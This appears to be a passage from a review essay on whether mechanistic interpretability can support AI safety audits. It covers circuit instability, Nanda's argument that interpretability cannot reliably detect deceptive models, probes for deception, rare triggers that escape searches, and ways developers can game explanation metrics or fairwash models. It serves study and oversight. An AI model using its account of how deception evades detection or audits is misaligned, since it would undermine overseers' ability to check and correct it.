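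Circuits that look different may also describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small language models copying sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of widely shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. But *Explanation Multiplicity* ran a functional test on its own set of circuits and found they were not interchangeable.

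Tolerating several explanations is hardest to justify when a report has to predict behaviour on untested inputs. XOR has only four inputs, so every explanation that passes on all four makes the same predictions, but nobody can test a language model on every prompt. Suppose one circuit suggests that a model refuses requests because of their topic, and another suggests that it refuses them because of their blunt wording. If every test request was blunt, both circuits fit the data, but they lead to different predictions about a polite request for the same dangerous help. A team repairing the model can discover that its explanation is wrong by trying the repair, but a team vouching for the model has to think of the rival explanation and test prompts for which the predictions differ.

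### Finding a mechanism and failing to find one

One confirmed example is enough to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism. If strengthening a pattern of activations makes a model conceal information from its users, and suppressing the pattern makes it stop, the developer has a problem, even if no one understands the rest of the model. This test is essential because a pattern may respond to text about lying without causing the model to conceal anything.

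A claim that a model lacks some mechanism covers the whole model, so every gap in the search weakens it. The mechanism may be in a part of the model that the tools don't capture. It may stay inactive on the inputs the analysts tried, for example if only a certain date or password triggers it. Or the analysts may have recorded its activity without recognising it, because they weren't looking for it.

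A search succeeds only if it avoids all of these failures, so the chances multiply. Suppose the tools capture the relevant part of the model, the test inputs activate the mechanism, and the analysts recognise it, each with a 90% chance if the earlier steps succeed. The search then finds the mechanism in only 73% of the models that have it. With the 10% starting risk and 1% false alarm rate used earlier, a clean report still leaves a risk of about 3% that the model has the mechanism. These numbers are invented, and 90% is generous for each step.

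*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. Neel Nanda, who runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was responding to Amodei and others, who hoped that looking inside a model would reveal what behavioural tests miss, because a sophisticated model can say whatever its testers want to hear but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda used to believe this and now calls it "an isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability also fails. Models pack more features into their activations than they have neurons, a problem known as superposition, and the tools for separating those features make errors. An analyst who finds no deception therefore can't rule out that the tools missed it. Nanda asks whether understanding 90% of a model would be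 enough, or 99%, or 99.99%.

One commenter replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception circuit it contained, without having to find the circuit. Others doubted that this would work. One said that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of the tiny part of a model it addressed. Another pointed out that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact values of its features, so even the "understood" part might contain things that nobody understands.

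Another commenter argued that the search doesn't have to be complete. On this view, a highly capable model that is nearly aligned will either help its developers finish aligning it or systematically deceive them, so they only need to know whether the level of deception is high or low. That would make interpretability much easier, because analysts would have many chances to notice a mechanism in constant use. But this approach wouldn't help much with a mechanism that is active only after a rare trigger, and it wouldn't help with a danger that doesn't look like deception. A third commenter gave the example of an AI that restricts people's freedom for what it takes to be their own good, which a search for hostile intentions would miss.

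Probes provide some of the best evidence against Nanda's pessimism. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. When a commenter raised similar results, Nanda replied that probes might give more than 99% confidence in a well-studied domain on a well-studied model, but that it would be a shock if they did so in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

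This disagreement is hard to settle by experiment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers would need examples of genuine strategic deception by models, but have none they can be reasonably confident in. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a detector would catch real deception. Audits of models with planted faults partly avoid this problem, as long as the planted faults resemble natural ones.

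Nanda's conclusion is also more modest than the title suggests. It is a tentative forecast about research by humans, and large numbers of AI systems doing research might overturn it. The standard is very high, as Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A method could fall far short of that and still be worth using, and Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards that fail for different reasons. Nanda later edited the post to acknowledge that Amodei's essay never explicitly calls interpretability the only reliable path. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards work that it can check on current models.

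### Narrower absence claims

An absence claim becomes easier to support as it gets narrower. Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 neurons and could therefore rule out, for nine of the questions on which the models were confident, that two separate subsets would each change the preferred answer. This finding doesn't apply to the models' other neurons.

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, which testing on a sample cannot do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how a team used its understanding of 151 transformers, which had learned to pick the largest number from a list, to prove a minimum for their accuracy across all possible lists. However, these models are tiny and the task has an exact definition, which "deception" lacks.

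When neither exhaustive search nor proof is possible, a developer can still make a statistical claim. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from a specified set produce no failures, the failure rate for that set is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and the result does little to rule out a trigger that almost never appears in the set. A deliberate search for counterexamples is more likely than random sampling to find such a trigger.

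A developer could therefore defend a report that it found no sign of a particular mechanism in certain layers, on certain prompts, after a certain amount of effort to disprove the finding. This avoids Nanda's objection by giving up the broad claim, which is often the one a regulator cares about. The danger is that somebody will summarise the report as "no deception found" and leave out the limits.

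### Explanations from an interested party

Everything so far assumes that the analyst wants to find the truth. But if several explanations pass the same tests, a company can publish the one that suits it best without lying.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, while a bank explaining a loan rejection to a customer who might challenge it wants one that is hard to contest. They study explanations of single decisions, such as attribution scores or statements that an applicant would have received a loan with a higher income. They argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose which explanation to give.

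Their experiments show how much choice there is in explaining a prediction. Four attribution methods gave markedly different accounts of the same model's prediction for the same person. In a German credit dataset, each applicant had more than 100 possible explanations of the "you would have got the loan if" kind. Some methods compare the applicant with a reference group, and in a simple example, changing that group moved nearly all the weight from one feature to another. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a classifier trained on random labels, so a reader could learn very little about either classifier from them.

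The argument applies less directly to circuits, because Bordt and colleagues assume tabular data, explanations of individual decisions, and a provider whose interests conflict with the reader's. A circuit claim predicts what will happen when someone intervenes on the model, and another team can test that prediction, although Méloux and colleagues show that several conflicting accounts may pass the test. An AI developer and a regulator are also only partly adversaries, since neither wants a catastrophe and the developer's engineers may use the same analysis to fix the model. But once the developer wants to release the model, it has a reason to prefer the more reassuring account.

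In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a provider who is willing to deceive to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of skin colour and invents a different reason. In their setting, a user sends data to a remote service and receives a decision with an explanation, but cannot see the model, its weights or its training data. They assume, in the user's favour, that the service always gives an explanation that fits both the user's data and the decision.

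The service can still cheat. It can decide with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as age, then build and explain a substitute model that ignores age but gives the same decision for this user. For example, a bouncer who turns away a disguised 62-year-old because of age can truthfully say that the guest is in disguise and that a rule against disguises would lead to the same decision. Substitutes are easy to find, since half of all possible models that ignore the forbidden features give the same decision for any given person. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user with only one explanation cannot detect the substitution.

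With more queries, the user can look for an inconsistency, such as a 49-year-old in the same disguise who gets in. If the service uses a forbidden feature, at least one such pair must exist, but it may be hard to find. The researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data and swapped applicants' forbidden features. Swapping all four at once changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. By their estimate, a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that the service was not cheating. Treating the pairs as independent draws gives lower numbers, about 106 and 1,700. A regulator could easily run either number of tests, but a single customer probably couldn't, especially if the service limits queries. As with hidden mechanisms, finding one inconsistency proves the deception, but failing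 to find one doesn't rule it out.

### What changes when an auditor holds the weights

An auditor with white-box access can run the model privately and compare each explanation with what the model does, so the main assumption behind Le Merrer and Trédan's result no longer holds. White-box access does not solve several other problems.

| Problem | Auditor sees only decisions and explanations | Auditor holds the weights |
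|---|---|---|
| The provider explains a substitute model | One explanation cannot reveal this | The auditor can check the explanation against the real model |
| The provider limits queries | The search may end too early | Only time and computing power limit the search |
| Several explanations are valid | The auditor sees the one the provider chose | The auditor can generate others, but may have no way to choose between them |
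| The audited model is not the one in use | The auditor may query a special version | The auditor may hold the wrong weights |
| A mechanism is rare or unfamiliar | The auditor can miss it | The auditor can still miss it |

Cryptography can help stop a company from explaining a different model from the one it uses. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol in which a company publicly commits to one set of weights without revealing them, then supplies a mathematical proof that it computed each explanation from those weights with an agreed method. But the proof only shows that the company followed the method, which may itself be uninformative.

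Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, which shows up in the model's decisions. It works less well if a model behaves properly whenever it is being tested, and an auditor who suspects this needs to look inside the model. Their underlying point still holds, because the most important thing is that the examiner designs the tests. If the auditor has the weights but only reruns the developer's code on the developer's examples, the developer has still chosen the explanation. The auditor could avoid this by choosing the method, inputs and pass mark before seeing the developer's results.

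## Whether repeated analyses of the same model agree

An auditor who chooses the method independently may reach a different explanation from the developer's, even if both work honestly. Researchers have measured how much explanations of the same model vary, mostly on small models and simple language tasks.

### The same sentences, analysed thousands of times

Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) again examines GPT-2 small's behaviour on the sentences about Mary and John. It tests how often two competent analysts would file the same description of that behaviour under Annex IV of the AI Act.

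Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst makes when using software to find a circuit: the objective that guides the search, the method of switching off a connection, the altered sentences that supply replacement values, the metric that scores the remaining circuit, the pass mark, the wording of the prompts, and the sample of prompts. The options, all taken from published implementations, combined into 18,480 planned analyses. Every analysis using one of the seven search objectives crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the pass mark, so 7,561 analyses produced a result. Mahale registered the plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome in advance.

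A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the people who oversee the system. The statement places the behaviour mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses picked at random give different statements. If N is the total number of analyses and n is the number that gave a particular statement, the flip rate is 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)], where the sum is over all statements. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 of the 45 possible pairs agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69.

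The filing criterion uses a simpler number, the share of analyses that give the most common statement. A provider may file that statement if the share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. In the example the share is 0.5, so the statement fails even at a tolerance of 20%, which requires eight out of ten analyses to agree. This tolerance is generous, because two of those ten analyses picked at random would still disagree at least 36% of the time, while Mahale's separate test for instability set its limit at a flip rate of 20%.

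The measured flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine statements. The most common statement, that the behaviour is in a distributed circuit in the early layers, had a share of 41.1%, far below the 80% that the loosest tolerance requires. The second most common, that it is in a sparse circuit in the late layers, had 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either one.

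### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The two most common statements contradict each other less than they appear to. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, which is nearly a third of all the connections in the model. Every circuit of 5,000 connections or more led to the "early, distributed" statement, and by the paper's counts these circuits account for about 87% of the results with that statement. A ten-connection circuit may contain only the last steps before the answer, so the two statements could both be accurate about different parts of the computation. But someone reading the two filings would see only that one provider located the behaviour early in the model and another located it late.

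When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27%. This is still above the 20% limit, and it averages over very different cases.

| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
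| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, discovered circuits were more stable than random sets of connections of the same size, with a flip rate of 27% compared with 42%, so the software does find something about the model. Random sets were more stable between 500 and 2,000 connections, but only because a random set that large touches nearly every component and so always gets the same description. The zero in the bottom row is equally suspect, because analysts can agree perfectly about a circuit that is too big to be informative.

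A standards body could try to reduce the disagreement by prescribing some of the settings. Prescribing the metric helped most, but the flip rate was still 59%. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. The method of switching off connections and the choice of altered sentences together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size, but prescribing the method only lowered the flip rate to 70%. If a regulator prescribed every setting, all analysts would agree by construction, whether or not those settings gave the right answer.

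Mahale instead wants providers to list the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and report how many lead to the statement they file. This would make the weakness visible without requiring a regulator to decide which setting is correct. But it would also give providers a reason to list few settings and to make vague statements, such as "the model uses its attention heads", which would pass at any tolerance.

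The 73.2% figure weights every combination equally, so it is not the chance that two working analysts would disagree. Analysts tend to use the default settings and might agree more often. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared, and no result seems to have been published by early December 2026.

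### Scores that depend on the test

Analysts differ in how they test a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found no two the same. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit. Its discoverers had switched off everything outside it and reported that 87% of the model's preference for the right name remained. Other reasonable tests gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did, or below 0%, meaning it favoured "John".

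Some of the choices behind these swings look trivial. Scores depended on whether the researchers switched off whole components or single connections, and whether the replacement value came from one altered sentence or an average over many. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave much higher scores than comparing the averages. The circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences, where a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

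Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extreme values to the score's denominator, which is the strength of the model's own preference for one word over another. When that preference is weak, the denominator is close to zero, so a small error becomes a very large percentage. They found that the absolute gap between circuit and model was usually small in these cases.

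Other disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known beforehand. One connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the value to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. When the researchers compared each search method's result with the circuit that was correct for its way of removing connections, all three methods they tried recovered that circuit perfectly.

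Careful reporting can resolve many apparent conflicts, which helps researchers more than regulators. A regulator wants to know why a model refuses dangerous requests and has no view on whether word positions count as part of the task.

A developer can also raise an explanation score deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) examines explanations that highlight the words behind a decision, such as "great" in a positive film review. Two common scores test these explanations by deleting words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency compares its confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text.

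Texts with missing words look unlike ordinary reviews, so the team trained a detector to recognise them and wrapped it around the original model. The wrapped model gave the usual answer on ordinary reviews, but when the detector recognised a text with missing words, it output whatever confidence would raise the score. For one attribution method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it.

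The trick requires altering the model, and Hsia and colleagues do not suggest that any company has done this. But an auditor can't treat these scores as proof of a good explanation when the developer controls the model and knows the test. Two of Mahale's four metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are scores of this kind, and just over half of the 7,561 results relied on comprehensiveness alone.

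### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when only the data changes. For each setting, they drew new samples from the same set of prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two such circuits had an overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The results were less stable on Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and more modern model, than on GPT-2 small. Disagreement about connections would matter less if the competing circuits did the same thing.

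Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, the effect typically varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size. The fast approximations that analysts use on larger models added so much noise that the variation often exceeded the average effect.

Changing the analyst's settings had larger effects. In one case, two circuits for the same task, with 28 and 10 connections, shared only 3, though each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. Two circuits for the Mary-and-John task had an overlap of 0.07, but they contained only 6 and 9 connections, and both disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. We can learn little about the model from their low overlap, because neither circuit explained it well.

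Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds a tentative threshold of 0.8. A developer could easily add a circuit's average overlap to a report. Most of the circuits behind their 0.56 average would presumably fall below the threshold.

A better search method can remove some of this variation. Wu and colleagues built one that found circuits as faithful as the standard method's and at least as consistent across samples. However, the circuits still varied with the wording of prompts. In GPT-2 small, sentence patterns that all tested subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits from one group had almost nothing in common with circuits from the other. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap, about 0.80, when they paraphrased prompts, perhaps because they averaged over whole datasets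 while Wu and colleagues examined sentences one at a time.

The effect of wording is the more serious problem for safety, because users can phrase a request in many ways. In one example, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and applied it to another, where the model then favoured singular verbs. A developer who strengthened a refusal circuit found on one style of request could similarly make the model less likely to refuse requests phrased differently.

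Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence that differences between circuits can be harmless. Their 75 circuits for copying sequences largely relied on a common core. In their largest model, two searches on fresh samples of equally common words found circuits with an overlap of only 0.39. But connections that appeared in the circuit for only one range of word frequencies kept 81 to 97% of their benefit in other ranges. Removing a circuit also reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases.

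The team checked that their test could detect a real difference between circuits, since a test that always found them interchangeable would be useless. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules used different components. The test correctly found that these circuits did different things.

Mahale used the same measure of agreement and reached the opposite conclusion about the Mary-and-John circuits. Pairs of circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on about 60% of sentences, which is almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. The studies differ in task, model and what they varied. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. Mahale also included many tiny circuits that were right only about half the time, and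 inaccurate circuits can fail in many different ways. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, so their disagreement concerns a small number of errors.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also found evidence of stability. It tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, from the same family that Makou and colleagues used. Individual components entered and left the circuits, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same.

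A claim about what a circuit does seems safer than a claim about where it is. "Removing these connections stops the behaviour" can still hold if a second analysis picks somewhat different connections, while "the behaviour depends on the early layers" may not. Claims about what a circuit does still need a strict test. Makou and colleagues found that a common shortcut, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

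### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

Analysts can also agree because their method gives the same sort of answer for every model. A random control tests for this by applying the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the explanation of the random network looks as good as the explanation of the trained model, that quality is no evidence that the method has found anything the trained model learned.

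*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. The paper describes how attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of random networks.

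Adebayo and colleagues made random controls well known in the field with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. The paper argues that a useful map should change when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, because the weights contain what the model has learned. Some maps hardly changed. According to a later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation was one of the methods that failed, although its maps had done well on other measures.

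Failing such a test does not always show that a method is unreliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on images with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the random model. If an image contains only one object, a map that outlines it may look right for any model, so the original failure may be partly due to the choice of images.

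Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored each feature by having a language model write an explanation of it, then use that explanation to judge which words in new passages activated the feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

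A random network can still have features that are easy to explain, because it receives real text and its activations preserve some of that text's structure. A feature that responds to one particular word may describe the network accurately even though the network has learned nothing. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference. The gap between trained and random models was also clearer for the smallest models, so these scores may be less useful for large ones.

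Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction was a random vector that training could not change. In another, training could turn the direction by up to about 37 degrees from a random starting point. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when researchers used their features to edit the model's behaviour. The 37-degree limit is fairly loose, so some features in the second version may have learned a good deal, and the result is a stronger argument against the benchmarks than against sparse autoencoders.

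The team's other experiment is more relevant to claims that a feature is absent. The team created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and checked how many of them four autoencoder designs recovered. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9%, and the best recovered 43%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. If real models resemble this simulation, a feature that activates only after a rare trigger is among the least likely to appear in a developer's catalogue, even when the autoencoder's average scores are good.

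Some findings pass their controls. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for 175 features directly in the activations of three language models. The same search found none of these features in random versions of two of the models and 11 in a random version of the third. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) has a more mixed result. It reports that supervised fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activations that is much larger than the difference between repeated runs. The trace was about as clear when the researchers replaced their trained autoencoder with a random one. This supports the claim that the training left a trace, but it also shows that detecting the trace doesn't require the autoencoder's learned features. The researchers tried one random autoencoder, so this control is only a first check.

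Random controls take little compute compared with training a model, and a regulator could reasonably ask for them. A method that passes these controls may still miss a hidden objective, because telling a trained model from a random one is much easier than telling a safe model from an unsafe one.

### Reviewing explanations after publication

Much of this evidence comes from researchers checking someone else's published result. Journals and conferences give them little reason to do so, and a failed replication or a software bug rarely leads to a publication. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Michael Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made their results impossible to compare. Until then, an outsider had no good way to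 decide which to trust.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a study after publication. Anyone could add replications, criticisms, and negative or partial results, and the authors could revise their claims. Experts would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on a random model and reporting results on unfavourable examples. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If researchers found a faithfulness test unreliable, they could find every conclusion that relied on it.

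This would probably have exposed several of the problems described in this section sooner. A user could have reported the search objective that always crashes, and the seven incompatible ways of testing circuits would have been easier to notice. Mahale's 27% and 73% figures could appear next to the circuits they apply to. Some tools are moving in this direction. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and using circuits, includes case studies showing where circuits help more than comparable baselines and where they do not.

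Lan and colleagues admit that the platform would be of little use without active participants, and they warn that passing a checklist could make a study seem more rigorous than it is. Continuous review also can't settle every disagreement, because some networks have several valid explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found in their work on XOR. For safety reports, access is the bigger obstacle. Anyone can rerun an analysis of GPT-2 small or the Pythia models and publish the result, because those models are open. Outsiders can do this for a leading commercial model only if the developer grants them white-box access. Even then, a release decision will usually come long before volunteers have finished their review.

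## Misleading explanations and the people who read them

Officials and customers often have to judge an explanation by reading it, so a misleading one can do harm even if experts would eventually reject it.

Researchers have mostly studied deliberate manipulation of tools older and simpler than circuit analysis. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a biased classifier can look harmless under two popular attribution methods. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced that term for explaining an unfair model with rules that look fair. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that someone can alter an image network so that feature visualisations mislead viewers about what parts of the network respond to.

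Such explanations are hard to detect from outside. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that fairwashed explanations can also fit a model's decisions about people whose cases the company did not have to explain, so testing an explanation on new people may not expose it. They propose taking all the simple explanations that closely match a model's decisions and measuring how much they vary in how fair they make the model look. If the range is wide, a flattering explanation is weak evidence, since the company could have found one for an unfair model too. *SHLIME* (2025) instead tries to make the attribution methods themselves harder to fool.

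### What access to the weights changes

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can match a model's decisions perfectly and still hide what the model uses. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, but only one is acceptable to use. If the model uses the prohibited input and the explanation mentions only the acceptable one, the explanation still matches the model on every case in the data, so no score based on agreement can reveal the problem. Real inputs are rarely identical, but a postcode can predict race well enough for an explanation to leave race out and still predict the model's decisions accurately.

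White-box access largely removes this weakness, because an analyst can change only the prohibited input and see whether the decision changes. But the analyst has to think to test the right input.

White-box access helps less if the developer has altered the model itself, because an analyst who runs a standard visualisation tool on the real weights will get the same misleading picture as everyone else. To catch this, the analyst has to compare the picture with the network's activations on ordinary inputs, or use a second tool that the developer did not anticipate. The papers on manipulation show only that such tampering is possible, and a company would take a considerable risk by doing it to a model it might later have to hand over.

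Choosing what to show is much easier. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) also describes this risk for banks, and an AI developer has even more to choose from. For example, a developer might publish a report on how a model refuses requests for weapons advice, based on short English prompts and showing the five clearest of the 40 features it examined. Every statement in the report may be true, and an analyst who reruns the code will confirm the results. But the report does not show whether the model would sabotage a software project, whether it would also refuse after a long conversation in another language, or what the other 35 features do. Access to the weights helps only if the analyst is free to investigate those questions.

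Explanations can also mislead people when nobody intends them to. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds no cause of deception among them, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team could be wrong, because a feature with a harmless-looking label might still contribute to deception.

### Law students and a biased bail model

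Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations change people's decisions. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

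The model was a short list of if-then rules, so students could read it directly. The researchers also wrote three other rule lists as explanations, each matching the model's decisions about 97 to 99% of the time. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
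|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between 9% and 88%. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not protect them from being misled.

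The students reasoned sensibly. They objected to race and gender when they saw them, and nearly everyone who read the second explanation rejected the model. Whether an explanation helped or harmed depended on what its writer had included. But the study had no acceptable model for comparison, so we cannot tell whether explanations made students worse at telling good models from bad ones or just more willing to approve any model.

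Six other students could request different explanations, for example of how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group is too small to prove much, but the result suggests an easy safeguard, letting the readers of a report ask for analyses that the developer did not include.

### Readers who can see the model's internals

Showing people the whole model might solve the problem of selective explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its size, by a fixed number and added up the results. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the fixed numbers.

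In the first two experiments, people who saw the internals of a model with only two features were the best at guessing what it would predict, which was the one clear benefit of seeing the internals. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than others did, although most people would have done better by accepting the predictions.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly mispriced. It added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's internals corrected this error less than people who did not. A rough conversion of the reported statistics gives a difference of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate.

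The third experiment found no such difference. Its participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have helped them notice the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. With the warning, people who saw the model's internals did about as well as those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

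The researchers found these difficult cases by looking at the model's internals, noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, and designing apartments to exploit this. Yet showing participants the same information made them less likely to correct the fault. An interpretability team could likewise produce an analysis that is very useful to the team but distracts the officials who receive it.

Professionals might read such material more carefully. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two common interpretability tools. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to notice. For one, they had set the age of some high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

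On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Two easy questions, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today, raised that average. Participants noticed the four problems hidden in the data itself in only 11 of 44 cases. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the jump at 38, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it.

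Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and machine learning practitioners. About half saw correct charts. The others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least influential features appeared most important. The mislabeled charts reduced people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but had no detectable effect on how ready they thought it was for deployment or on how many voiced suspicions. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

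For each type of chart, at most 6% of participants accurately described the axis that showed a feature's score, and around half did not understand it at all. More experienced participants and those who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings. Participants worked from prepared results and could not explore the data, so the survey may underestimate what they would notice in their own work. It is still worrying that machine learning specialists approved a model at the same rate after seeing deliberately wrong charts.

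### Irrelevant science in an explanation

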